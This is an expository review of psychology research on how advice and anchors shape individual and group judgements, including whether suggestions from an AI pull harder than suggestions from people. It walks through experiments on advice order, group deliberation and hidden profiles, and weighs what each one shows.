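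In their design, a judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while one or more advisers only offer opinions. In the usual order, called judge-first, the judge answers a question, sees the advice and then gives a final answer, which lets researchers calculate the weight of advice. In the advice-first order, the judge sees the advice before answering. The advice is often just a series of answers on a screen, taken from an earlier participant or generated by a computer. That makes the experiment artificial, but charm, status and argument can't explain why the judge changed their answer.

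Sniezek and Buckley had judges answer two-choice general-knowledge questions either before or after seeing two advisers' answers. Judges who saw the advisers' answers first were more overconfident in their final answers than those who answered first. This is hard to interpret because each judge rated their own final answer, and the order may have changed which answers they gave and how often those were right. Testing whether the order affects how far people trust advice would require everyone to rate the same advice.

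### The illusion of confirmation

*Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) reports three experiments on this question with students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The students dated 100 historical events, such as the fall of the Roman Empire, the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company and Verdi's composition of *Aida*. In the first experiment, 40 students served as advisers by giving their best guesses. Each adviser's dates went to two other students, one who guessed before seeing each date and one who saw it first. Both knew only that the adviser was a randomly chosen earlier participant, so they had no reason to think the adviser knew more than they did.

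Everyone then judged how likely it was that the true date fell within a range around the adviser's date. The range was wider for older dates. It ran from 1910 to 1930 if the adviser said 1920, and from 1460 to 1580 if the adviser said 1520. By this point both groups had the same information, which was the adviser's date and whatever they already knew about the event. If people simply combine advice with their own knowledge, the two groups should have been equally confident.

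Students who guessed first were typically 46 years away from the adviser's date, while those who saw it first were 12 years away. (These are averages of logarithms converted back into years, so that a few enormous misses about ancient events don't dominate.) This gap proves little by itself, since someone who has seen a reasonable guess ought to make some use of it. The confidence ratings are more informative. Students who guessed first put the chance that the range contained the true date at 48.1 per cent on average, and those who saw the advice first put it at 53.1 per cent. The range contained the true date 18.5 per cent of the time. Both groups were far too confident in the adviser, partly perhaps because the rating scale started at 50, but the group that saw the advice first was more so.

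In the second experiment, all 151 students had the same adviser, whose accuracy had been about average in the first experiment. The advice-first students were again more confident (54.3 per cent compared with 50.9). Some of them also rated how much the adviser had influenced each guess, from 0 to 10, and their most common rating was 10, so people knew they were using the advice. But making these ratings had no detectable effect on their guesses or confidence.

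The third experiment tried to separate intended from unintended influence. Each of 88 students gave two guesses for every event. The first was their "own" guess, which they were to make independently of the adviser. Advice-first students had to give the date they would have guessed without seeing the adviser's. Judge-first students gave their own guess before seeing the advice, so it really was independent. The second was a "final" guess, in which students could use the adviser's date as they liked.

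| | Judge-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of "own" guess from the adviser's | 57 years | 22 years |
| Typical distance of "final" guess from the adviser's | 22 years | 14 years |
| Confidence in the adviser's date | 48.8% | 54.4% |

The change from a student's own guess to their final guess reflects deliberate use of the advice. The difference between the two groups' own guesses reflects what Koehler and Beauregard call contamination, an influence that people don't intend and aren't fully aware of. Judge-first students' final guesses came within 22 years of the adviser's through deliberate use of the advice. Advice-first students' own guesses were already that close, even though they were trying to ignore the advice, and they then used it deliberately as well.

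Suppose a student would date *Aida* to 1820 without advice, and an adviser says 1880. If she guesses before seeing the advice, she sees a gap of 60 years, moves a third of the way and answers 1840. If she sees the advice first, her initial guess might be 1850. She then moves a third of the remaining way and answers 1860, having counted the same advice twice. She also believes that she and the adviser independently came within 30 years of each other, which seems a good reason to trust the adviser. Koehler and Beauregard call this extra confidence an illusion of confirmation, because her guess seems to confirm the adviser's but was partly based on it.

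The advice-first students' final guesses were closer to the adviser's because their own guesses had started closer. Koehler and Beauregard considered a simpler explanation, that people give more weight to whatever they hear first, but both groups gave their own guess similar weight relative to the adviser's when forming their final guesses (0.62 for judge-first students and 0.68 for advice-first students, a difference within chance). When they accounted for how close the students' own guesses were to the adviser's, the difference in confidence between the groups fell from 5.5 percentage points to 0.3.

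That analysis fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a student could both guess near the adviser's date and trust the adviser more simply because the date sounds right to her. The instruction to ignore the advice is also strange, because a student with no idea when the Ming dynasty began has little else to go on and may knowingly give a date near the adviser's. But if she knew she was copying, her guess would give her no reason to trust the adviser more. The confidence ratings are therefore better evidence of unnoticed influence than the "own" guesses.

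The same thing could happen with themes. If Ines reads a colleague's list before the transcripts and then writes a similar one, she may think they found the same themes independently. The more carefully she read the transcripts, the more convincing this would seem to her, even if the colleague's list had affected which passages she noticed.

### Moving away from good advice

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared the same two orders in five studies and found something close to the opposite. People who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, so fewer of their estimates were close to the advice than in the judge-first group. By representative advice they mean the median estimate of people who had seen no advice, which half of those people would guess above and half below.

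The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of the studies, in which 605 people guessed the age of someone in a photograph and earned a small bonus if they came within three years. Half received advice about the age before they saw the photograph. The others guessed first, then saw the advice and could revise their guess. Everyone believed the advice was another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group. Those who saw the advice first had less confidence in it.

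Their explanation is that advice can reassure people only if they already have a guess for it to confirm. Someone who guesses 41 and then sees the number 40 feels reassured and settles on about 40. Someone who guesses 55 doubts the advice and mostly ignores it. A person who sees the advice first has no guess to confirm, so she starts from 40, studies the face for signs that the number is too high or too low, and settles slightly above or below 40. In another of the studies, participants who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for additional cues.

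Other research supports the idea that advice can reassure people. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people made their own estimate before seeing advice. The closer the advice was to their first estimate, the more their confidence in their final answer rose. People were also especially likely to leave their estimate unchanged when the advice was close. Someone with a low weight of advice, meaning they moved their estimate little or not at all toward the advice, may therefore still have used it as a check.

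People who see advice before judging can end up closer to it on average than people who judge first, even if fewer of them end up very close to it. Suppose the advice is 40 and there are ten people in each group. In the judge-first group, six people settle on exactly 40 because the advice reassured them, and four stay 11 years away because they ignored it. In the advice-first group, all ten end up 3 years away. The advice-first group is closer on average (3 years against 4.4), although nobody in it answered 40. Koehler and Beauregard measured the typical distance from the advice, while Rader and colleagues looked at how many estimates were close to it.

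The opposite results for confidence need a different explanation, which may be the quality of the advice. Koehler and Beauregard's adviser in the later experiments was typical only in overall accuracy, and could still give an unusual date for any particular event. Judge-first students' dates typically differed from the adviser's by more than 50 years, which is unlikely to have reassured them. With median advice, many judge-first participants find that they agree with the adviser. So seeing advice first may raise confidence when people would otherwise have disagreed with the advice, and lower it when they would have agreed. This would reconcile the findings, but it's an inference from two sets of experiments that also used different tasks. People judging a face have some evidence with which to question the advice, while most students dating "Ming Dynasty begins in China" have very little.

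Rader and colleagues also tested bad advice in an experiment with 1,232 people. A participant might read, for example, that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw such advice first stayed too close to it, which hurt their accuracy. When the advice was good, people who saw it first moved away from it, so it helped them less than it should have. Overall, people who judged first gave more accurate answers, though both groups did better than people who received no advice.

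In their fifth study, Rader and colleagues found that people also pushed away from median anchors in classic anchoring tasks. Ordinary anchoring experiments would miss this because researchers usually choose high and low anchors and compare the average estimates. If one person moves from 40 to 37 and another moves from 40 to 43, their average is still 40. The push fits the idea that people start at an anchor and adjust, but here adjusting takes them away from a number that was already about as good as they were likely to get.

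A reader given a sensible list of themes could make a similar mistake. If most people who read the transcripts would choose "rigid shifts", someone who sees that theme first may look for a problem with it and replace it with a less apt one. She would look less anchored, but her account would be worse.

### When having no opinion helps

Judging first also has a drawback. Once people have an opinion, they tend to give other people's too little weight, a habit known as egocentric discounting. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) summarises the usual finding that people's best guesses would be more accurate if they relied on advice more, because separate errors partly cancel out. Suppose a man is 40 and two people guess 34 and 48. The first person is wrong by 6 years if they keep their own guess, but by only 1 if they average the two.

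In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested what happens when people can't form an opinion of their own. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods and earned a little money for each answer close to the truth. In the full-view condition, students saw the name of the food and gave an estimate, then saw five other people's estimates and gave a final answer. In the blindfold condition, a letter replaced the name, so students might have to estimate the calories in a serving of "K". Their only information was six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

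The blindfolded students were more accurate, with an average error of 66.0 calories compared with 76.2 for the full-view students. The advice did help the full-view students, whose first estimates had been wrong by 91.2 calories on average, but averaging all six opinions would have reduced the error to about 55. They did only about as well as if they had averaged two of the six opinions chosen at random. In 52.5 per cent of cases they kept their first estimate unchanged.

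One possible reason is that writing down an estimate had committed them to it. In the second study, with 89 participants, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel therefore didn't ask for a first estimate. Full-view participants saw the food's name and six estimates together. The errors hardly changed, at 76.0 calories for full view and 66.1 for the blindfold. Knowing the food's name was apparently enough for people to form an opinion and favour the estimates near it. Seeing advice early therefore can't alone explain the blindfold's advantage, since full-view participants in the second study saw the advice straight away and did no better than those in the first, who had answered beforehand.

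The third study, with 92 participants, delayed people's opinions instead of preventing them. Those in the blindfold condition first gave an estimate based only on five other people's estimates. They then learned what the food was and could change their answer, which they did about 80 per cent of the time. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44 to 60 per cent, but their average error barely changed, from 63.9 to 66.2 calories. Full-view participants' average error was 78.2 calories. In all three studies, blindfolded participants were more accurate but less confident than those who could see the name.

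Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel argue that egocentric discounting happens because people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for anyone else's. A student who remembers reading the label on a bag of rice can weigh that memory, but she can't see what led a stranger to write 320. Other researchers suggest that people think their own opinions are better. A third possibility is that a person's first estimate acts as an anchor, in which case anchoring could lead people to ignore advice as well as follow it. Treffenstädt reports that direct comparisons support this explanation less than the other two. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also doubt that a wish to seem consistent caused the discounting, because their participants answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for being right.

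Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's results seem to contradict those of Rader and colleagues, whose advice-first participants were less accurate even though they too saw the advice before what they were judging. The number of advisers probably matters. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel gave people five or six randomly chosen opinions, so one absurd estimate stood out or at least had less effect on the average. Rader and colleagues gave people one piece of advice. If it was wrong by 20 years, a person without an opinion had nothing to compare it with. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's blindfold condition, people also had to work out an answer from the advice alone, which may have encouraged them to treat the opinions evenly.

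Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge that blindfolding may be hard to use in practice, and that it matters less when the judge knows more than the advisers. It has a more serious drawback when the judgement is an interpretation. Marek could combine five colleagues' counts of the nurses who blame workload without opening a transcript, but he couldn't tell whether all five had misunderstood what the nurses meant by "workload".

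### What judging first protects, and what it costs

Judging first gives people a record of what they thought before the adviser could influence them. If the adviser's view then matches theirs, the match is evidence that the view is right, at least if they haven't both relied on the same faulty source. Judging first also limits the damage from one very bad adviser. But people become attached to their first view, which may be no better than the adviser's, and often don't change it at all.

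Koehler and Beauregard point out that if people give advice too little weight, contamination might make their judgements more accurate by pulling them towards the advice unnoticed. Suppose Marek should move halfway towards his colleague's count but would choose to move only a third of the way. If seeing her count first has already shifted his own, his final answer may be about right. If her count is badly wrong, the same shift makes his answer worse. Either way, he would overestimate how far they had agreed independently, so an accurate answer wouldn't mean that his confidence in it was justified.

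When people judge first, they can also bias the advice they then receive. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to mention their own conclusion when they ask for help. If Marek tells his colleague that he counted eight and asks whether that sounds right, her answer may drift towards eight. He formed his judgement independently but she did not, so her agreement may give him an illusion of confirmation. He could avoid this by writing down his count and asking for hers without mentioning his own.

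Nearly all of this evidence comes from numerical judgements about dates, ages and calories. Treffenstädt's practical reason is that a number shows how far someone moved on a single question. When people choose between options, researchers can only count how often the final choice matches the advice, so they need many questions to get a precise measure. Most of the controlled evidence also comes from laboratories and online panels. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found two distinct bodies of research, laboratory experiments and observations in organisations.

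A few experiments suggest that both contamination and discounting can occur without numbers. Koehler and Beauregard describe a 1993 experiment in which Kelley and Lindsay showed people plausible answers to general-knowledge questions and told them the answers were wrong. People still gave those answers more often, and more confidently, than if they hadn't seen them. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite a 2003 study by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people who had already chosen one of three options made poorer use of other group members' opinions. But the general-knowledge questions had correct answers, and in the other study people were given the three options. Ines has to work out the possible themes before she can choose among them, and these experiments don't show how seeing someone else's list would affect that step.

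## How do groups handle an insight that arrives early?

Other people can protect someone from a bad early insight by noticing what is wrong with it, but they can also make matters worse if they all adopt it and then treat their agreement as a sign that it is right. Experiments have found both effects. Which one occurs seems to depend a good deal on whether the group's members already hold different views when they begin to talk.

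### When a group meets an anchor

Averaging several people's estimates helps less when they have all seen the same anchor, because the anchor moves every estimate in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove that shift. Suppose three colleagues would estimate on their own that 6, 8 and 10 of the twenty nurses blame workload, for an average of 8. If they all hear the number 16 first and each moves a quarter of the way towards it, their estimates become 8.5, 10 and 11.5, and the average rises to 10. The estimates are also closer together, so the colleagues may feel more confident in their answer even though they have less reason to be.

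Discussion might achieve more than averaging, since people can question each other's reasons. In *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, people with a high or a low anchor made decisions alone, then in a group, then alone again. The anchors influenced groups much as they influenced individuals. But discussion helped somewhat, moving people's choices further from the anchor.

In three studies reported in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, De Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018) found that cooperative groups anchored. The effect was weaker when members were competitively motivated or under process accountability, meaning they expected to have to justify how they reached their decision and not just the decision itself. Perhaps people who are competing are more suspicious of any number they are given. But competition seems a risky remedy, because it also gives members a reason to withhold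 what they know.

De Wilde and colleagues also tested two ways an anchor might affect a group. It might change what each member wants before the discussion has had much influence, or it might distort the discussion itself, for example if members mostly mention facts that fit the anchor. The researchers found evidence that anchors influenced individual preferences early, but none that they biased the exchange of information. If that is right, a chairperson who makes sure that everyone speaks and every fact is discussed is acting too late. Collecting written estimates before anyone sees the anchor would help more.

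It isn't obvious why accountability helps if anchors don't work by distorting the discussion. Accountability is supposed to motivate groups to understand a problem, and *Motivated information processing and group decision-making* (2007) predicted that groups with strong motivation of this kind would talk more about information and less about preferences. Members who expect to explain themselves may think harder before they settle on a preference. A good discussion might also undo a shift that began in people's heads.

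The first opinion voiced in a group can anchor everyone who speaks later. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, used a model of deliberation to show that the order in which members speak affects the consensus they reach, even if they are all rational within the limits of their abilities. A much simpler model illustrates how. Three people privately think the answer is 4, 8 and 12, respectively. The first speaker gives their own number, and each later speaker gives the number halfway between their own and the average of those already given. If they speak in that order, the group hears 4, 6 and 8.5, which average about 6.2. In the reverse order, it hears 12, 10 and 7.5, which average about 9.8. If they had written down their numbers before speaking, the average of the written numbers would have been 8 in either order.

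### Trusting a partner's bad information

Groups can also follow early suggestions that aren't numerical. Goyal (2017), in *Designing Tools for Collaborative Sensemaking During Complex Crime Analysis*, describes how Reddit users tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013. Once one user had implicated someone, others searched for evidence against that person and ignored evidence that didn't fit. They ended up publicly accusing the wrong person. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much the first accusation mattered.

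Several research teams have made such comparisons using versions of the same murder mystery. *Effects of Implicit Sharing in Collaborative Analysis* (Goyal, Leshed and colleagues, 2014) describes it in detail. Two students sit in separate cubicles and play detectives. Between them, they have 20 documents on six unsolved murders and a current case, with about 40 suspects and witnesses. A serial killer committed four of the unsolved murders. Twelve clues help identify the killer, and the most important is in a witness report from the current case, which isn't one of the killer's murders. Both partners have four of the clues, and each has four more that their partner can't see. They have an hour to find the killer, and many pairs fail.

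When two detectives hold different documents and neither can solve the mystery alone, each has to rely on the other's account of documents they haven't read. Kang, Kane and Kiesler (2014) found that people mistook inaccurate information from a remote collaborator for useful help, and solved the problem less well than people who received only raw data. The researchers used the term "teammate inaccuracy blindness" for this tendency to treat a collaborator's information as sound whatever its quality. Accurate information from an additional collaborator could help people overcome it.

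This looks like the opposite of egocentric discounting, in which people trust others too little. The difference may depend on what people know for themselves. Someone estimating the calories in a bowl of rice can use their own opinion to doubt a stranger's answer, but a detective has no opinion about a witness statement that only the partner has seen. Trusting the partner is also reasonable in this task, since a detective who ignored every note would almost certainly fail. But detectives make a mistake when they keep trusting the notes despite signs that the notes are wrong.

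One possible remedy is to ask people to judge information before they use it. Kane, Kiesler and Kang tested this in *Inaccuracy Blindness in Collaboration Persists, even with an Evaluation Prompt* (2018). Drawing on 1970s research which found that filling in an evaluative rating scale can change how people look at something, they designed a prompt to make the detectives more sceptical. It partly succeeded in the first experiment, but participants in a larger one were still blind to the inaccuracies. The larger experiment deserves more weight, and it suggests that a general reminder to be critical isn't enough. A detective who rates a partner's notes without seeing the documents behind them may have little basis for a low rating.

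Partners can still benefit from sharing early ideas. Goyal and colleagues had 34 pairs solve the mystery. Half used software that showed partners each other's notes in real time, while the other half saw only their own notes and had to share them by chat. People who automatically saw their partner's notes remembered more of the relevant clues and found the software more useful. Nobody had planted errors in these notes, so they probably did more good than harm overall. Early sharing spreads bad ideas as well as good ones, and inaccuracy blindness makes it hard for people to benefit from the good ones without being misled by the bad.

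### Teams that start from the same belief

Training doesn't necessarily stop groups from clinging to an early interpretation. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment in which Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave pairs of US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario. Each pair decided which of three routes the enemy would probably take and said how confident they were. The pairs then received three rounds of reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

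The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen, although reports this evenly balanced should have made them less certain. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their view, but they gave it less weight than a supporting one, and sometimes decided that the enemy had planted it to deceive them. Pairs who had chosen different routes couldn't all have been right to grow more confident. The experiment doesn't show whether having a partner made the problem worse, because it had no analysts working alone for comparison.

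Cheikes and colleagues looked for the same bias in 24 people working alone. They used a real case, the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause investigators never conclusively established. There were three theories: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction produced a spark, or a sailor deliberately set off the explosion. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence, arranged so that friction looked weakest at first but strongest by the end. They gave more weight to evidence that confirmed what they currently believed. They discounted contrary evidence, but still recognized it as contrary.

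*The CACHE Study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) adapted the Iowa case for teams of three, which allowed a comparison of groups with individuals. The 27 participants, mostly university students, each played an expert from the Navy, Sandia National Laboratories or the FBI, and the software first showed them evidence for that organisation's theory. They received 80 items in four blocks of 20. The complete set favoured none of the three theories, so an unbiased person should have ended up giving each about 33 per cent.

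Everyone worked alone on the first block and, by the end of it, gave their assigned theory 58 per cent on average. For the remaining blocks, a third worked with two people who had started from the same theory, a third with people who had started from the two other theories, and a third continued alone. Teammates could chat and look at each other's analyses, but each person gave their own final verdict.

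| Belief in the theory they started with | After the first block | After the last block |
|---|---|---|
| In a team with the same starting theory | 57% | 72% |
| In a team with different starting theories | 56% | 43% |
| Alone | 62% | 43% |

People working alone or in mixed teams mostly corrected their early bias as the balancing evidence came in. People in like-minded teams became more biased, although the software had given them the same evidence by the end. Mixed teams were no better at this than individuals, but they could collaborate without reinforcing one another's mistakes.

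Participants recorded their reasoning in a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each theory, which let Convertino and colleagues look for the source of the bias. In all three conditions, people favoured their own theory when choosing evidence for the table. They included 79 per cent of the evidence for it and 64 per cent of the evidence for its rivals. The conditions differed more in how people judged the evidence they had included. People in like-minded teams, and to a lesser extent those working alone, rated support for their own theory as more important than support for the others. In mixed teams, this difference was small enough to be due to chance. Working with someone who holds a different theory may not change which evidence people collect, but it may make them give less weight to the evidence for their own.

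These results come from only three teams in each condition. Convertino and colleagues analysed the 27 participants as individuals, but teammates influenced each other, so one unusually stubborn team could have raised the average for all like-minded teams. Their finding is more believable because earlier research by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found the same pattern in face-to-face groups.

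The study is also relevant when an insight reaches a whole team at once. If a colleague sends round a list of themes before anyone has read a transcript, three researchers who would have formed different views may all start from the same one, which would make a mixed team like-minded. Each would also hear the others repeat themes from the list and could mistake this for independent support, as in the illusion of confirmation.

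### A successful remedy, cited as proof of harm

Goyal and Fussell (2016), in *Effects of Sensemaking Translucence on Distributed Collaborative Analysis*, tried to keep pairs of students playing detective from settling on a suspect too soon. The twenty pairs had 50 minutes to solve the murder mystery. Ten pairs used software with shared notes and a chat window. The other ten also had a window for listing hypotheses, with columns for evidence for and against each, and a row of figures representing suspects. The row started with four unnamed figures to remind pairs that there were suspects still to find. A figure became darker whenever someone mentioned that suspect, so a pair could see if they were talking about one person too much.

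With the additions, 75 per cent of participants identified the killer, compared with 30 per cent without them. Participants who had the additions also recalled more clues, 4.3 on average compared with 2.9. Goyal and Fussell describe both differences as significant, but the difference in clues narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The difference in identifying the killer was much clearer (p = 0.004), but that figure probably overstates the evidence, because the test seems to have treated the 40 participants as independent. Partners had worked together for 50 minutes and presumably often named the same person. If eight of the ten pairs had succeeded with the additions and three of the ten without, p would be about 0.07.

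Participants rated the workspace less useful with the additions (2.95 out of 5) than without them (3.68). Goyal and Fussell suggest several reasons, including the effort of writing hypotheses down, the number of things to watch on the screen, and people's tendency to credit themselves for their success. Contrary to the designers' intent, many participants filled in the hypothesis window late, once they had more or less decided, and seldom entered evidence against a hypothesis. Some used the row of figures to check that they weren't concentrating on one case. Because every pair had either both additions or neither, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

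Cheng and Houben cite only Goyal and Fussell's study as evidence that people can fixate on an insight they see too early. That study tested a remedy for the problem and relied on earlier research for evidence of the problem itself. It didn't compare pairs who received an early insight with pairs who didn't, or measure how soon each pair settled on a suspect.

In their review of earlier research, Cheng and Houben cite the work on inaccuracy blindness and conclude that if one analyst fixes on the wrong suspect too early, the others will probably follow. That inference is sensible, but inaccuracy blindness, as they describe it, concerns the quality of a partner's information, not its timing. Each step from the original experiments to their conclusion is small, but together the steps turn a finding about bad information into one about early insights.

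Software designed to prevent early fixation helped people find the killer, which is some indirect evidence that fixation may have been holding them back. But the additions could also have helped by getting partners to share more information or by giving them a tidier record of what they knew.

### Experiments that test the harm directly

The best evidence that hearing other people's views early can harm a group comes from Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (2010). They used hidden profiles, which are problems where the best option becomes apparent only when people combine what each of them knows. The murder mystery has the same structure, but a choice between two job candidates is a clearer example.

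Suppose Anna has six strengths and three weaknesses, while Ben has four strengths and three weaknesses. If every point counts equally, Anna is the better candidate. But each of three interviewers knows all three of Anna's weaknesses but only two of her strengths, and all four of Ben's strengths but only one of his weaknesses. No two interviewers know the same strength of Anna's or the same weakness of Ben's. All three therefore arrive preferring Ben, and they will discover their mistake only if they pay attention to what the others know.

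The first three experiments described in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) involved no live discussion. Participants read some information about job candidates, and some were then told which candidates the other group members preferred, though these preferences were invented. All participants then received the information that the other members supposedly had. Those who hadn't been told the preferences were more likely to choose the best candidate. Poor communication can't explain this, because everyone had the complete information.

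Participants who knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the information, and a memory test supported this explanation. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ruled out two other explanations, that people were defending their own position and that the preferences had given them more to take in. The harm occurred even when one of the other members favoured the best candidate. In the fourth experiment, 180 students met face to face in 60 groups of three, and groups that began by sharing their preferences were again far less likely to choose correctly.

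The main effect was that people read less carefully, whatever the preferences were, so this isn't quite anchoring. It is closer to the resource-rational idea that people stop when further effort seems unlikely to be worthwhile. Someone who knows that two colleagues have already made up their minds may see little point in studying the file. As in the study by de Wilde and colleagues, though, the early information affected individual members directly, so an open and thorough discussion wouldn't necessarily have corrected the problem.

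These four experiments, including one with real groups, support Cheng and Houben's worry much more strongly than the study they cite. They are still limited by their design, because in a hidden profile the experimenters arrange the information so that people's first preferences are usually wrong. In ordinary life first preferences are often right, and a group that shares them might reach the same decision an hour sooner. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90 per cent of group discussions begin with people exchanging their preferences. If that habit did as much damage everywhere as it did in these experiments, groups would presumably have noticed. The participants also chose from a list of candidates, whereas people interpreting transcripts have to come up with the options themselves.

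These experiments compared early preferences with none at all, so they also don't show that an insight does more harm early than late. Reeve's *Misleading a group to ineffectiveness* describes an experiment on timing with 79 online groups of up to five people. The groups spent five weeks on a murder mystery, receiving evidence for four weeks and naming the murderer in the fifth. The researchers left 31 groups alone and interfered with 48. In week 2, half of the 48 received misleading evidence pointing to an innocent character, and in week 4 an undercover member of the research team distracted them in the chat. The other half were distracted in week 2 and received the misleading evidence in week 4.

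Groups that received the misleading evidence early were more likely to fail than groups that received it late or groups that had no intervention. Reeve's explanation is that early misinformation becomes part of how a group understands the problem, whereas a group that meets it later has already given more attention to credible evidence and had time to become cohesive. Both sets of misled groups went through the same two interventions, so the difference between them must have come from the order or from chance. But the groups that were misled early were also distracted late, just before they had to name the murderer, and the late distraction may have been what hurt them. Reeve's summary gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

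Reeve also reports that cohesion, which the researchers measured by how closely members matched one another's writing style, was lowest in the groups that received misleading information. Reeve argues that the misleading evidence weakened members' commitment to their shared goal and made them less willing to voice disagreement. Members could also have become less cohesive because they were making no progress on the case. Either way, a bad early lead can ruin an investigation by dividing a group, as well as by making a like-minded team steadily more confident in the wrong answer.

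## Does an anchor from a machine pull harder than one from a person?

Suppose the three researchers learn that their five themes came from a professor of nursing, not an AI. They might take the same list more seriously, or less seriously. Experimenters usually study a source's influence by showing people the same answer under different labels. They have found that people move about as far towards a number from an AI as towards one from an expert, and somewhat further towards an algorithm's number than towards a crowd's. But the label is only a small part of the difference between an AI and a colleague, and it may affect only the part of the influence that people notice.

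### Lawyers, students and dice

A number can work as an anchor even when its source has no authority. Lawyers are a good test of this because their training teaches them whose opinion should count. *Blind or Biased* (Englich, 2006) reviews experiments in which lawyers read a realistic case file, considered a suggested sentence and then chose their own. In one of them, a first-year computer science student played the prosecutor in a rape case. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) reports that judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. This gives an anchoring index of about 0.35, close to the 0.36 for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

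The judges might still have suspected that the student's number had a sensible basis, so in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack used random numbers. Judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months on probation and were told clearly that the number was random. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and gave their own sentence. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded to give three or nine months. In both experiments, people who saw the higher number gave longer sentences.

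In their review of legal experiments, Bystranowski and colleagues put the effect at 0.71 standard deviations for the announced random number and 0.80 for the dice. Both effects are large, but only 39 and 52 people took part, and with the margin of error, the dice effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4. Random numbers had weaker effects or none across the much larger set of studies in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, so the true effect of the dice may well be towards the bottom of that range. Of the junior lawyers, 79 per cent said the dice number was irrelevant to their decision, so up to a fifth may have thought it relevant and used it on purpose.

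Numbers from people with no standing in the court also affected sentences. In one experiment, a journalist asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than either one year or three years, and the choice of number shifted sentences by 0.83 standard deviations. In another, a spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" The heckler's effect was less consistent, at 0.92 in one comparison and 0.16 in another. According to Englich, experienced judges moved as far as junior lawyers did and felt more certain of their answers.

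### What authority adds

So an anchor doesn't need authority, but authority might strengthen it. *When Relevance Matters* (Gloeckner and Englich, 2015) tested this in two studies of sentencing. A relevant anchor might be a professional judge's opinion on the case, and an irrelevant one a lay judge's opinion on an unrelated case. Relevant anchors influenced sentences more than irrelevant ones when the anchors were high, but not when they were low. Gloeckner and Englich call their results a bit mixed.

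Bystranowski and colleagues calculated that high and low anchors in the second study produced sentences 1.49 standard deviations apart when the anchors were relevant and 0.74 apart when they were not. Their other figures are harder to reconcile with the original report. In the first study, by their calculation, relevant anchors moved sentences no further than irrelevant ones. In the second, relevance strengthened the effect of the low anchor but not the high one, the reverse of what Gloeckner and Englich describe. Each comparison involved only 30 to 44 people, so these finer differences are probably unreliable. Across all the legal experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, relevance made almost no difference (0.59 standard deviations for relevant anchors and 0.52 for irrelevant ones).

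Credibility is narrower than relevance, because two people can give the same number for the same question and differ only in how much they seem to know. In a study from Wake Forest University, *Source credibility and similarity of self-generated and externally-provided anchors predicts final responses*, people answered two trivia questions and then saw a number from a source they believed to be more or less credible. They moved further towards the number and were more confident in their final answers when the source was more credible, and also when the number was close to their own first answer. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* describes earlier work with the same result for credibility, in which the credible sources knew the subject and the others didn't.

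A similar pattern appears when people judge how intense someone else's emotion is, a task closer to interpretation. Relevant anchors influence these judgments more than irrelevant ones, but irrelevant anchors still have an effect, according to *Age similarities in the anchoring effect in emotion intensity judgment*.

Both facts make sense if the pull has two parts, one unnoticed and one deliberate. Suppose Ines would say, without help, that 8 of the 20 nurses blame workload, and she then considers the number 16. Suppose also that considering any number draws her view a quarter of the way towards it without her noticing, in this case to 10. If the 16 came from a die, she stops there. If it came from a colleague she respects, she also moves on purpose, perhaps half of the remaining way, and answers 13. The colleague's number has moved her by 5 nurses and the die's by only 2, although the unnoticed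 part was the same in both cases.

On this view, credibility affects how much people deliberately use a number but not its automatic pull. The Wake Forest participants recorded an answer before they saw the anchor, so any change they made afterward was probably mostly deliberate, and credibility did affect how much they changed. The junior lawyers had little reason to deliberately use a number from a dice roll, but their answers still shifted toward it.

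Duane Wegener, Richard Petty and colleagues offer a different account, based on research into persuasion. As Bystranowski and colleagues summarise it, an anchor can influence people through careful thought or with very little thought. People who aren't thinking carefully may come to favour an answer because of their mood or because the source seems credible. If that is right, a source's credibility could influence people before they have weighed anything up, as well as through a considered decision to rely on it.

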